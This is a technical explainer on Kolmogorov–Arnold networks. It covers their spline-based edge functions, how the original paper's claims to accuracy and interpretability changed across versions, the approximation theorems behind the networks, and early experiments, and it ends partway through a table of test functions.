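# Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim to be both more accurate and more interpretable

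## What Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are and what was claimed for them

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a kind of artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parts that a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Eight researchers at MIT, Caltech and Northeastern University introduced the design in April 2024. Their paper, *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024), offered it as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard building block of deep learning. It claimed that KANs were more accurate than MLPs and more interpretable, meaning that a person could look inside a trained network and understand what it computes.

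Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who showed in the 1950s that one can build any continuous function of several variables from functions of one variable and addition. Their theorem inspired the architecture, though the networks people train differ in width and depth from the one the theorem describes.

### One layer of each kind

Both kinds of network pass numbers through layers of nodes, from the inputs in the first layer to the answer in the last. Each node has a connection, or edge, to every node in the next layer. The two designs differ in where their adjustable parts are.

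In an MLP each edge carries a single number, its weight. A node multiplies every incoming value by the weight on its edge, adds the results together with a constant, and puts the total through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that training never changes:

$$y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{j,i}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

In a KAN each edge carries a whole function of one variable, the edge function $\phi_{j,i}$. Training shapes these functions, and the node does nothing except add:

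$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

A small network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and one output can be drawn as two dots on the left, one dot on the right, and a line from each input to the output. In an MLP, each line has a weight, and the output dot applies a fixed nonlinear function to the weighted sum of the inputs. A KAN instead gives each line its own learned function of one variable, and the output dot adds the results. A deep network of either kind is a sequence of such layers, each feeding the next.

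A list of node counts gives the shape of a network, so [2, 1, 1] means two inputs, one middle node and one output. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to divide one positive number by another, and it had this shape after they removed the superfluous nodes. The edge from $x$ had become a logarithm, the edge from $y$ a negative logarithm, and the last edge an exponential, so the network computes $x/y = \exp(\log x - \log y)$. Given 6 and 2, the middle node adds 1.79 and −0.69 to get 1.10, and the exponential of 1.10 is about 3. An MLP can also approximate division very closely, but a reader would not find a logarithm in its weights.

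### The curve on an edge

A computer cannot adjust "a function" as such. It needs a list of numbers that determine one, and Liu and colleagues used B-splines for this. A B-spline is a smooth curve put together from short polynomial pieces. One divides the range of the input into $G$ intervals (the grid size) and chooses the degree $k$ of the pieces (the order, usually 3). This yields $G+k$ bump-shaped basis functions $B_i$, each of which is zero except over a stretch of at most $k+1$ neighbouring intervals, and the curve is a weighted sum of the bumps:

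$$\text{spline}(x) = \sum_i c_i B_i(x)$$

Training adjusts the coefficients $c_i$. With $G=5$ and $k=3$ on the range from −1 to 1, the grid points lie at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and eight coefficients determine the curve. Changing one coefficient moves the curve only near its bump.

The edge function in actual use has a second ingredient, a fixed curve called the SiLU, which stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones:

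$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} + w_s\,\text{spline}(x)$$

The scale factors $w_b$ and $w_s$ are also trainable. Liu and colleagues admit that they are redundant in principle but keep them to control the overall size of the function. The SiLU term matters more, because composing splines quickly raises the polynomial degree. A cubic spline is locally a cubic polynomial, so composing two gives degree 9 and composing three gives degree 27, which causes numerical problems in deep networks. Adding the simpler SiLU term to each spline lets the network keep low-degree parts. The spline starts out close to zero, so at the beginning of training an edge function is little more than a weight times a SiLU, and a KAN is almost an MLP that applies its nonlinearity before its weights.

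Values inside a network drift during training, so the program re-centres and stretches each spline's grid to follow them, for instance from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3]. The user can also make the grid finer partway through training. The program then fits a new spline with more intervals to the old one, and training continues from there. An MLP has no equivalent of this refinement, and enlarging one means adding nodes and usually training the larger network from scratch.

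It is debatable how deep the difference between KANs and MLPs goes. If the grids are fixed, a KAN layer amounts to expanding each input into $G+k$ fixed bumps and taking weighted sums of them, and an MLP also consists of weighted sums of fixed nonlinear functions. In the ICLR conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept as reasonable the criticism that KANs can be rewritten as MLPs and vice versa. They leave the question of how the two differ in training and generalisation to future work.

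### Parameters, operations and error

A network with $L$ layers of edges and $N$ nodes in every layer has $N^2L$ edges. An MLP needs one weight per edge, so its parameter count is of order $N^2L$. A KAN needs a list of coefficients per edge, so its count is of order $N^2L(G+k)$. With $N=100$, $L=3$, $G=5$ and $k=3$, that is 30,000 parameters for the MLP and 240,000 for the KAN. A KAN with the same number of parameters as the 100-wide MLP would have a width of only about 35. The case for KANs on accuracy therefore depends on their needing far fewer nodes, and Liu and colleagues say that they usually do.

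A network's size can be measured by its parameters or by the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input, abbreviated FLOPs. In an MLP the two rise together, since each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A KAN must also compute the values of the bumps, which it does recursively, and this takes more operations as $k$ rises. A KAN and an MLP with the same number of parameters can therefore need different numbers of FLOPs, and their running times can differ even when either count is equal. Liu and colleagues report that KANs usually train about ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They attribute this partly to the edge functions all being different, which stops the hardware from pushing a large batch of numbers through one function at once, and partly to not having tried hard to optimise the code. When they write that a smaller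 KAN beats a larger MLP, they mean a KAN with fewer parameters.

Papers in this literature usually measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predictions and true values. Lower is better, and the RMSE is in the same units as the quantity predicted. The error that matters is the one on examples held out for testing, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still predict new ones poorly.

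### A one-layer KAN is an additive model

Strip a KAN down to one layer and one output, shape [n, 1], and the formula reads

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2) + \dots + \phi_n(x_n)$$

Statisticians call this an additive model and have fitted such models since the 1980s, often using splines for the curves. Its attraction is that a reader can understand it completely. If a model of house prices is the sum of a curve for floor area and a curve for age, the age curve shows exactly how the predicted price changes with age, whatever the floor area.

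The inputs of a [2, 1] KAN cannot interact, because its output is a function of one input plus a function of the other. For any additive function of two variables, $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$ equals zero, because every term cancels. For the product $xy$ the same expression equals 1, so no [2, 1] KAN can multiply two numbers, however fine its grid.

A second layer with a single edge, shape [n, 1, 1], applies one more learned curve to the sum. The result is still close to an additive model. Statisticians call an additive model with an outer function a generalized additive model, though they more often choose the outer function in advance than learn it. The division network above has this form. So do two of the test functions on which Liu and colleagues compare KANs with MLPs, $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and the exponential of an average of squared sines in 100 variables. They note that KANs are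 "somewhat related" to generalized additive models but leave the connection outside the scope of the paper. The connection deserves more attention, since some of the most readable KANs in the paper are additive models with one extra curve.

Wider and deeper KANs can represent functions that additive models cannot, but they are harder to interpret. Multiplying two inputs, for example, needs a KAN of shape [2, 2, 1]. When Liu and colleagues trained one to multiply, the network left after pruning (deleting the parts that contribute little) used the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$. When they built one by hand, they used $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$. The two networks have the same shape and compute the same function, but the curves on their edges differ. The function determines each curve of an additive model up to a constant, provided the inputs vary independently, whereas the curves of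 a deeper KAN are only one of several ways to represent the function. Curves past the first layer also take hidden sums as input rather than measured quantities.

### How the wording of the two claims changed

The claims exist in at least three wordings, and the differences are not cosmetic.

| Version | Accuracy | Interpretability | Limits in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First abstract, April 2024 | "Much smaller" KANs match or beat "much larger" MLPs in data fitting and in solving partial differential equations | KANs outperform MLPs; they are easy to visualise and to interact with | None |
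| Later preprint, Liu and colleagues | "Smaller" KANs match or beat "larger" MLPs in function fitting | As before | Both claims hold "on small-scale AI + Science tasks" |
| Conference version, Liu and colleagues | KANs are more accurate in function fitting and in solving partial differential equations | Now the leading claim: KANs suit cases "when interpretability is desired" | Training could be slower |

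Between the first abstract and the later preprint, Liu and colleagues removed the word "much" in two places and limited the claim to certain kinds of task. This narrowed a claim about neural networks in general to one about small scientific problems, many of which have a short formula behind them. But the abstract of the conference version drops the phrase about small-scale tasks and again lists partial differential equations (equations that relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time) among the areas where KANs do better. Liu and colleagues moved the caution to the body of the paper, where they name the relatively small scale of their examples as the major limitation of the work.

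Liu and colleagues also changed the emphasis. They argue for accuracy first in the preprint and interpretability first in the conference version, where they explain that interpretability was their original motivation. In both versions, the claims are about "KANs", a family of networks that ranges from a single edge to many thousands, and neither abstract claims that a single trained network has both properties. The preprint ends by recommending that readers try KANs if they care about "interpretability and/or accuracy" and slow training does not bother them. The "and/or" leaves open whether one network can be both accurate and interpretable, which is the most interesting part of the question.

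Later papers have not always repeated the qualifications. Azarpour and Kazemi (2026) open the abstract of *SW-KAN*, dated 2 October 2026, by describing KANs as "offering enhanced interpretability and parameter efficiency", with no restriction on the task. They later call both advantages "empirically validated". For parameter efficiency, they cite the original paper and name the kinds of benchmark involved, function regression and partial differential equations, but they name no test of interpretability. They introduce a KAN with a different family of edge functions and compare it with other KANs. None of the four contributions they list is a test of interpretability.

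Their edge functions also differ greatly from the ones for which Liu and colleagues made the claim. Each is a polynomial in $e^{\tanh x}$, which can be plotted but lacks the local bumps of a B-spline, and it is unclear whether a scientist would recognise it as easily. One paper cannot show how common it is to present greater accuracy and interpretability as settled background, but it shows that an author could still do so two and a half years later.

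### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Interpretability, unlike RMSE, has no agreed definition. Liu and colleagues themselves note that scientists in different fields may disagree about which functions are simple. In the KAN literature, "interpretability" has at least three meanings, and claims about each need different evidence.

Sometimes interpretability means only that a reader can tell which inputs matter. Liu and colleagues draw a trained KAN as a diagram in which edges fade as the output of their functions gets smaller, so an input whose edges have nearly vanished looks irrelevant. This is useful, but MLPs allow something similar, since one can calculate how strongly an MLP's output responds to each input. The result also depends on how one measures size. For pruning, Liu and colleagues use the average absolute value of the edge function over the data, so an edge function with a large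 constant value would count as important even though it carries no information about its input.

A more demanding kind of interpretability is the ability to see the curve on each edge, and so whether the effect of an input rises, levels off or oscillates. A KAN has an advantage over an MLP here, because its curves are the model's parameters and nobody has to estimate them afterwards. How much this helps a reader depends on the number of curves and the depth of the network. A [2, 1, 1] KAN has three curves, while the [784, 100, 10] KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits for the conference version has 79,400.

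In the strongest sense, an interpretable network is one that can be written as a closed formula, a textbook-style expression in named functions. To get one, the user replaces each learned curve with a named function, such as a sine or a logarithm, suitably shifted and scaled. This step is called symbolification, and it can fail even when the curve is easy to see. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$, where $J_0$ is a rapidly oscillating function known as a Bessel function, the network reproduced the oscillating curve numerically, and a reader can see it clearly. Software that matches curves against a list of named functions cannot identify it unless the list includes Bessel functions.

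### Whether readability costs accuracy

The combination of claims matters because of an older dispute about whether a model that people can read must predict less well. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods and that simple, readable functions do not make the best predictors. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that this trade-off need not exist. For high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and medicine, she wanted readable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. She noted that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful columns, and that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Her argument is strongest for tabular data of this kind and weaker for images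 and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself.

Rudin argued that a readable model need not be less accurate. Liu and colleagues went further, reporting that one change of architecture improved both readability and accuracy. There is a decent argument for why this might be possible. A KAN becomes harder to read as edges are added, but its precision also grows with the grid size $G$, and a finer grid improves each curve without adding new ones. The diagram of a [2, 1, 1] KAN has three curves whether each is divided into five intervals or a hundred. When a small KAN's shape matches the structure of the problem, the network could be both readable and accurate.

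The same paper contains reasons for doubt. Liu and colleagues give separate recipes for accuracy (refining the grid) and interpretability (pruning and symbolification). They describe the choice between a simpler and a more accurate formula as a "knob" the user can turn. In their examples the simpler formula is usually slightly less accurate, though in one case it was slightly more accurate. The argument from grid size also depends on a small network shape fitting the function. When no such shape exists, or nobody can find it, the only way to reduce the error further is to add nodes, and in a network of width $N$ each extra node in a middle layer adds $2N$ curves to read.

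## What the mathematics guarantees

Whether a small KAN can fit a given function is partly a mathematical question, but the theorem that gave the networks their name does not settle it, although it seems to at first.

### The representation theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked whether one can build every continuous function of three variables out of continuous functions of two. He guessed that one cannot. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, recount how Kolmogorov outlined the opposite answer in a short note of 1956, and how Arnold proved it for three variables in 1957. Later that year Kolmogorov proved the general theorem. For any continuous function $f$ of $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous one-variable functions $\phi_{q,p}$ and $\Phi_q$ such that

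$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

The formula has ten inner functions $\phi$ and five outer functions $\Phi$ for two inputs, and 210 inner and 21 outer functions for ten inputs. With n inputs, it is a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. Vitushkin (2004), in *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions*, called the theorem the most brilliant result of the work that Hilbert's question prompted, although the algebraic form of the question was still open at the time.

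In Kolmogorov's representation, the same ten inner functions work for every continuous function $f$ of two variables, and only the five outer functions depend on $f$. A reader would therefore learn nothing about $f$ from plots of the inner functions. KANs depart from the theorem by fitting their inner functions to the data, and Noorizadegan and colleagues describe the design as "inspired—rather than dictated" by the theorem.

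The theorem also doesn't determine the shape of the one-variable functions. They are continuous, but their graphs can be fractal, meaning they stay jagged however far one zooms in. A B-spline cannot approximate such a curve well with a reasonable number of coefficients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it led machine learning researchers to largely dismiss the theorem.

### Irrelevant or relevant

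Researchers began to dismiss Kolmogorov's theorem as irrelevant to neural networks soon after Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that it could help to explain multilayer ones. Girosi and Poggio published *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant* in 1989, and argued the case at length that year in an MIT memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*.

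Poggio and Girosi's main objection is that Kolmogorov's inner functions are too rough for a network that learns from examples. Such a network has to give similar answers to similar inputs, or noise in the data will make its answers unreliable, so its units must be fairly smooth. Poggio and Girosi compare the inner functions to hashing functions, which scatter data across a table. Rougher functions also take more digits to store to a given accuracy, so a computer with finite precision would reproduce Kolmogorov's formula badly.

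They also objected that the outer functions depend on $f$ in a way that no fixed form with adjustable parameters can express. Each outer function is at least as complex as $f$, measured by the bits needed to write it down. On this view, the formula only moves the difficulty of learning $f$ into the outer functions.

In 1954 the Soviet mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin had already ruled out a version of the theorem with smooth functions in place of the jagged ones. As Poggio and Girosi report his result, for any number of derivatives $r$ there are functions of two variables with $r$ continuous derivatives that cannot be built from addition and continuously differentiable functions of one variable. (A function is continuously differentiable if it has a slope everywhere and the slope never jumps.) Vitushkin measured the simplicity of a class of functions by, roughly, the number of derivatives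 divided by the number of variables. Functions with two derivatives score 1 if they have two variables and 2 if they have one, and functions with a higher score cannot generate all those with a lower one. Vitushkin's result holds however many times the functions are nested, so adding layers does not get around it.

Vitushkin (1964), in *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables*, extended the negative result to some analytic target functions, which are smooth enough to equal a power series near every point. The proof covers linear superpositions, a restricted way of combining functions of fewer variables.

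In *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, Kůrková (1991) replied to Girosi and Poggio that networks need only approximate a function rather than represent it exactly. The jagged functions in Kolmogorov's proof are limits of smooth ones, so one can stop the construction at a finite stage. Her account of the construction also shows what kind of object the theorem provides.

Each inner function is a kind of staircase. Adding one staircase per input divides the $n$-dimensional cube into small boxes, and the sum stays close to a different value on each box. The outer function converts this sum into the value of $f$ in that box. This fails in the gaps between boxes, where the staircases climb, so Kolmogorov used $2n+1$ staggered copies. Each coordinate of a point can fall into a gap in at most one copy, so at most $n$ copies fail at any point, and the remaining $n+1$ or more are a majority. Making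 the result exact requires adding ever smaller steps around every step, which makes the curves fractal.

The theorem's network is essentially a lookup table, and a finite version is very large. Kůrková estimated that $nm(m+1)$ and $m^2(m+1)^n$ units in the two hidden layers would be enough, where $m$ depends on the desired accuracy and on how fast $f$ varies. For ten inputs and $m=21$, the second number is about $10^{16}$. She also noted that other researchers had already proved, by less direct arguments, that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function. Both sides of the dispute had a point, because the theorem does bear on what networks can approximate but does not show how to build one that a computer could train, let alone one that a person could read. Three decades later, Schmidt-Hieber (2021) returned to the dispute, stressing that composing functions is essential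 to the representation and suggesting that extra hidden layers can therefore give networks unexpected properties.

### The theorem about KANs

Liu and colleagues' guarantee comes from their Theorem 2.1, which does not follow from Kolmogorov's theorem. They assume that the target $f$ equals a KAN of some shape, with any number of layers, in which every edge function has $k+1$ continuous derivatives (four for the usual cubic splines, where $k=3$). They then ask how much accuracy is lost by replacing each edge function with a spline on $G$ intervals.

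The error bound for approximating a single curve is classical. On an interval of width $h$, a cubic can match a smooth curve's value and first three derivatives at a point, leaving an error of order $h^4$. With $G$ equal intervals, $h$ is proportional to $1/G$, so the error is at most a constant times $G^{-4}$, or $G^{-(k+1)}$ for polynomials of degree $k$.

Liu and colleagues extend this to a whole network by replacing one layer at a time. Let $R_l$ be the change in the output when layer $l$ switches from ideal curves to splines, while the layers below it are still ideal and those above it are already splines. The total error is the sum of these changes:

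$$f - f_G = R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_{L-1}$$

An error made in a low layer passes through the layers above, which can magnify it. In the network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, the sum inside the exponential reaches 2, where the exponential has a slope of about 7.4. An error of 0.001 in the sum can become an error of about 0.007 in the output. This magnification does not depend on the grid to any important degree, so it goes into the constant, and the result is

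$$\max_x |f(x) - f_G(x)| \le C\,G^{-(k+1)}$$

The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, because each spline approximates a function of one variable. The full theorem also covers the derivatives of $f$, though the error bound grows by a factor of $G$ with each order of derivative. With cubic splines, the error in the first derivatives shrinks as $G^{-3}$, which matters for differential equations.

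With $k=3$, doubling the grid size cuts the bound 16-fold. When Liu and colleagues tested a [2, 1, 1] KAN on the function above, the RMSE fell roughly as $G^{-3}$, or 8-fold per doubling. A few test points had much larger errors than the rest, which they attributed to effects at the edges of the input range. The median error fell at close to the predicted rate.

The shortfall is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best splines that exist, not the ones that training finds. Liu and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the cause. The theorem also does not specify how many training examples are needed. On a finite training set, a fine enough grid begins to fit peculiarities of the sample, and the error on new points rises again.

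### The exponent in comparison

For a KAN of fixed shape, the number of parameters $N$ is roughly proportional to $G$, so the error bound also falls as $N^{-(k+1)}$. Liu and colleagues compare this exponent with two from earlier theory. One applies to approximating a function of $d$ variables with piecewise polynomials, assuming only that the function is smooth. The other applies to functions computable by a chain of operations on one or two numbers at a time. The table gives the values for eight inputs and cubic pieces.

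| What one assumes about the function | Exponent | Value for $k=3$, $d=8$ | Growth in parameters that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is smooth | $(k+1)/d$ | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| It is a chain of one- and two-variable operations | $(k+1)/2$ | 2 | 1.41-fold |
| It has a smooth KAN representation | $k+1$ | 4 | 1.19-fold |

With 100 inputs, the exponent in the top row falls to 0.04, so halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many parameters, while the exponents in the other rows do not change. Most of the contrast between 4 and $4/d$ comes from the assumptions about the function rather than from the architectures. The top row allows any smooth function, while the bottom row assumes a structure that makes the function easy to approximate. The middle row is a fairer comparison because it also assumes structure. Compared with that row, the KAN's advantage is a factor of two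 in the exponent, which comes from needing only curves where the other scheme also needs surfaces. This is a substantial gain if training can achieve it.

### Whether KANs beat the curse of dimensionality

The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the number of parameters or examples needed as the number of inputs rises. Poggio and Girosi illustrate it with results by the statistician Charles Stone. Approximating a twice-differentiable function of two variables to within 0.05 takes about 8,000 examples, and with ten variables it takes about a billion. If the ten-variable function has ten derivatives, 8,000 examples are enough again. So ways to avoid the curse were known before KANs, and all of them require assumptions about the function.

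Liu and colleagues write that their theorem shows KANs "beating" the curse of dimensionality. The claim depends on the function having a smooth representation, and by Vitushkin's theorem some functions have none at any depth. They argue that functions in science and daily life tend to be smooth and to have sparse compositional structure, and that physicists care more about typical cases than worst ones. This assumption is reasonable for textbook physics, where formulas combine a few quantities at a time. It is less obviously right for house prices or the course of an illness, and no theorem can settle the question.

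The other condition concerns the constant $C$. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, but $C$ depends on the function and on the representation chosen for it. Liu and colleagues state that $C$ will therefore depend on the dimension, and they leave the form of that dependence to future work.

Simple cases suggest how the constant $C$ in the error bound might behave. The 100-variable test function in the KAN paper takes the exponential of an average. If each of the 100 curves is off by 0.001, their average is off by at most 0.001. With a sum instead, the errors could add up to 0.1 before the exponential is applied. A large $C$ is not necessarily a problem, because the grid has to grow only as the fourth root of $C$, so a constant 10,000 times larger calls for a grid ten times finer. But if $C$ grew tenfold with every added input, 20 inputs would call for a grid 100,000 times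 finer, and the curse of dimensionality would return.

The two conditions also trade off against each other. A KAN can add and multiply, so every polynomial has a smooth KAN representation, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. One can therefore nearly always satisfy the smoothness condition by approximating the function with a polynomial, but the network may have to be very large. A general polynomial of degree ten in ten variables has 184,756 terms, and a KAN that computed it term by term would be neither small nor readable. The guarantee is most useful when the function has a compact smooth representation, which is also when a KAN can be readable.

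Even then, Theorem 2.1 guarantees nothing about interpretability. It applies to any smooth representation, and a function may have several, as the two ways of multiplying with a [2, 2, 1] KAN showed. Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't address interpretability either.

### Why depth matters

Liu and colleagues use one function to show why they did not stay with the two layers of Kolmogorov's formula:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = \exp\big(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2)\big)$$

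A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] computes $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$ in the order a person would. The edges of the first layer square the inputs, and its two nodes add the squares to give $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_3^2+x_4^2$. The second layer takes the sine of each and adds them, and the last edge applies the exponential. Four of the network's eleven edges carry the zero function. The functions on the other seven are infinitely differentiable, so Theorem 2.1 applies.

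A two-layer KAN has to do all this with one round of inner curves and one round of outer curves. Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that a [4, 9, 1] network can, but possibly only with curves too rough to learn. Liu and colleagues say that the function "may not" have a smooth two-layer representation. They do not prove that it has none, but in their experiments on a closely related function, a two-layer KAN did much worse than a three-layer one. On this account, the curves in Kolmogorov's formula are jagged partly because everything has to fit into two layers.

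Kolmogorov's theorem does not, however, describe networks with more than two layers. Liu and colleagues know of no version that does, so they have to assume that a suitable deep representation exists.

### Rewriting one network as the other

KANs and MLPs can, for the most part, represent the same functions, so expressive power gives little reason in principle to choose one over the other. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the original KAN paper, proved this by translating each kind of network into the other and counting the parameters.

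The construction starts from an MLP whose nodes apply the function $\max(0,x)^k$. With $k=1$ this is the ReLU, a standard choice in deep learning, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to $x$ for positive ones. On a bounded region, a KAN with the same width, at most twice the depth, and a grid of two intervals computes exactly the same function as the MLP. Each MLP layer performs two operations, and each can be written as a KAN layer. Multiplying by weights and adding is a KAN layer whose edge functions are straight lines. Applying the ReLU is a KAN layer in which each node passes its value through a single curve with one kink, which a grid of two intervals can represent.

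The translation increases the number of parameters by at most a constant factor. A ReLU network of width 100 with three layers has 30,000 weights. Its KAN translation has up to six layers with three coefficients per edge, or 180,000 parameters, which is six times as many. The ratio would be the same for a wider or deeper network. The translation also shows that a KAN is not necessarily readable. The KAN in this example would have up to 60,000 edges carrying straight lines and ramps, and would be as hard to interpret as the MLP it came from.

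An MLP can also reproduce a KAN. A spline with a given set of breakpoints is a weighted sum of functions of the form $\max(0,x-t)^k$, one for each breakpoint $t$, so the MLP can use one unit to compute this function for each breakpoint on every edge. For a KAN of width $W$, depth $L$ and grid size $G$, this takes an MLP of width $(G+2k+1)W^2$ and depth at most $2L$. The number of parameters rises from order $GW^2L$ to order $G^2W^4L$. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues put the increase at a factor of $G$, but their own counts give a factor of $GW^2$.

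For a small KAN of width 5 with two layers, five intervals and cubic splines, the same rough count gives 400 coefficients, against up to 360,000 weights for the MLP. Two qualifications weaken this as an argument for KANs. First, the count treats the MLP as fully connected, but a unit that builds one piece of one curve needs only that curve's input, so many of the weights could be zero. Second, Wang and colleagues' proof that the width is necessary covers only MLPs with one hidden layer for each KAN layer, and KANs in which every edge has its own grid. They do not know whether a deeper MLP could use fewer weights. They conclude that KANs with fine grids "may be more efficient" for certain functions, which is about as much as the proof supports.

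The translation into MLPs also leaves out the SiLU term that Liu and colleagues add to every edge function. The SiLU is not piecewise polynomial, so an MLP of this kind can approximate it but not reproduce it exactly. The theorem therefore covers a simplified version of the KANs people train.

Because any such MLP has a KAN counterpart, Wang and colleagues could apply known results about MLPs to KANs. For functions of $d$ variables known only to have $s$ derivatives, a very deep KAN with a two-interval grid and $P$ parameters reaches an error of order $P^{-2s/d}$. With four derivatives and ten inputs, this is $P^{-0.8}$. Without the assumption of a smooth representation, then, the exponent again depends on the dimension. Classical methods reach only half this exponent, but Wang and colleagues note that the gain requires storing parameters to ever greater precision and is not achievable in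 practice.

### What equivalence leaves out

Two networks that can represent the same function may not learn it equally fast, or at all. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error surface is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, progress along the flat ones is very slow. The condition number measures this unevenness as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For an MLP with a single hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units, it grows like $n^4$, according to *Singularity Formation* (2026), so doubling the width multiplies it by about 16. The flat directions correspond to rapid wiggles in the target, so these MLPs learn the broad outline of a function first and the fine detail much later, a tendency called spectral bias.

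Wang and colleagues show that a single KAN layer does not suffer from spectral bias. The layer is linear in its coefficients, so the squared error is quadratic in them, which let the researchers analyse its curvature directly. Their result covers only additive models, and they call the analysis "highly simplified". They also trained deeper KANs on waves of different frequencies, irregular functions of several variables and a differential equation with a rapidly oscillating solution. In these experiments, KANs consistently showed less spectral bias than MLPs.

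Whether this is an advantage depends on the data. Learning fine detail early clearly helps when the target is an oscillating solution to an equation. When the data are noisy, much of the fine detail is noise, so a network that learns it slowly has some protection against overfitting. Wang and colleagues think the weaker bias helps explain why other researchers found KANs more sensitive to noise. They suggest coarsening the grid as a remedy, but this gives up some of the precision that Theorem 2.1 offers.

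The analysis also assumes that inputs are spread evenly and independently over a cube. Successive values in a time series are correlated, since today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's. If two inputs are nearly equal, moving part of a curve from one to the other hardly changes the output, which creates the kind of flat direction that slows training. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the bias does return when inputs are correlated in this way.

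## The proposers' own accuracy experiments

Theorem 2.1 is about the best splines that exist, so experiments are needed to show whether training finds good ones. Liu and colleagues ran five sets of experiments. Four compared the errors of KANs and MLPs, and the fifth tested whether a KAN forgets old data when it learns new data. All five used functions whose values a computer can calculate directly, so the data contained no noise.

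### Refining the grid during training

The KANs in the accuracy experiments began with coarse splines, which the program made finer as training went on. Liu and colleagues call this grid extension. Suppose an edge has a cubic spline on 5 intervals and therefore 8 coefficients $c_i$. A spline on 10 intervals needs 13 coefficients $c'_j$. The program picks the ones that bring the new curve as close as possible to the old one, averaged over the inputs the edge receives:

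$$\{c'_j\} = \underset{\{c'_j\}}{\text{argmin}}\;\; \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\Big(\sum_j c'_j B'_j(x) - \sum_i c_i B_i(x)\Big)^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares regression, and the program runs one for each edge. If the new breakpoints include all the old ones, as when 5 intervals become 10 over the same range, the finer spline can reproduce the old curve exactly, so the switch does not reduce the network's accuracy.

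Liu and colleagues demonstrated the technique on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with 1,000 training examples and a KAN of shape [2, 5, 1]. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses its steps by estimating the curvature of the error surface. They refined the grid every 200 steps, from 3 grid points up to 1,000. The training error dropped after each refinement and then levelled off. At 1,000 grid points the optimiser stopped making progress.

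Test error fell at first but rose once the grid size $G$ passed about 50. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the turning point comes when the network has as many parameters as there are training examples. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has 15 edges and roughly $15G$ parameters, so with 1000 training examples the turning point would be at $G = 1000/15 \approx 67$, close to what they saw.

A [2, 1, 1] KAN, with three edges, reached a lower test error than the [2, 5, 1] KAN, and its error began to rise at a finer grid. By the same rule, the rise would begin near $G = 333$. This is the most favourable case for the claim to both accuracy and interpretability, since the network with three curves to read was more accurate than the one with fifteen. Pruning can find the smaller shape in this example, but with an unlucky random seed it left a larger network than necessary.

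Grid extension has other limits. When the training points lay on a regular lattice, the training error jumped as soon as the grid size approached the number of points in one direction. Liu and colleagues suspect their spline implementation but did not find the cause. The placement of the grid points also matters, especially when the inputs are clustered. *Systematic Study of Grid Adaptation Strategies in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* reports that moving the grid points to follow the data during training lowered the median error by 91.3% on one tightly clustered dataset. Without a safeguard that could undo a move, 18 of 20 runs collapsed.

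### Five functions with a known shape

Liu and colleagues first compared KANs with MLPs on five functions that they knew a small KAN could represent with smooth curves, and they gave each KAN a suitable shape.

| Function | Shape of the KAN | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| $J_0(20x)$, a Bessel function | [1, 1] | 1 |
| $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ | [2, 1, 1] | 3 |
| $xy$ | [2, 2, 1] | 6 |
| $\exp\big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_i \sin^2(\pi x_i/2)\big)$, 100 inputs | [100, 1, 1] | 101 |
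| $\exp\big(\frac12(\sin\pi a+\sin\pi b)\big)$, with $a=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $b=x_3^2+x_4^2$ | [4, 2, 1, 1] in the conference version | 11 |

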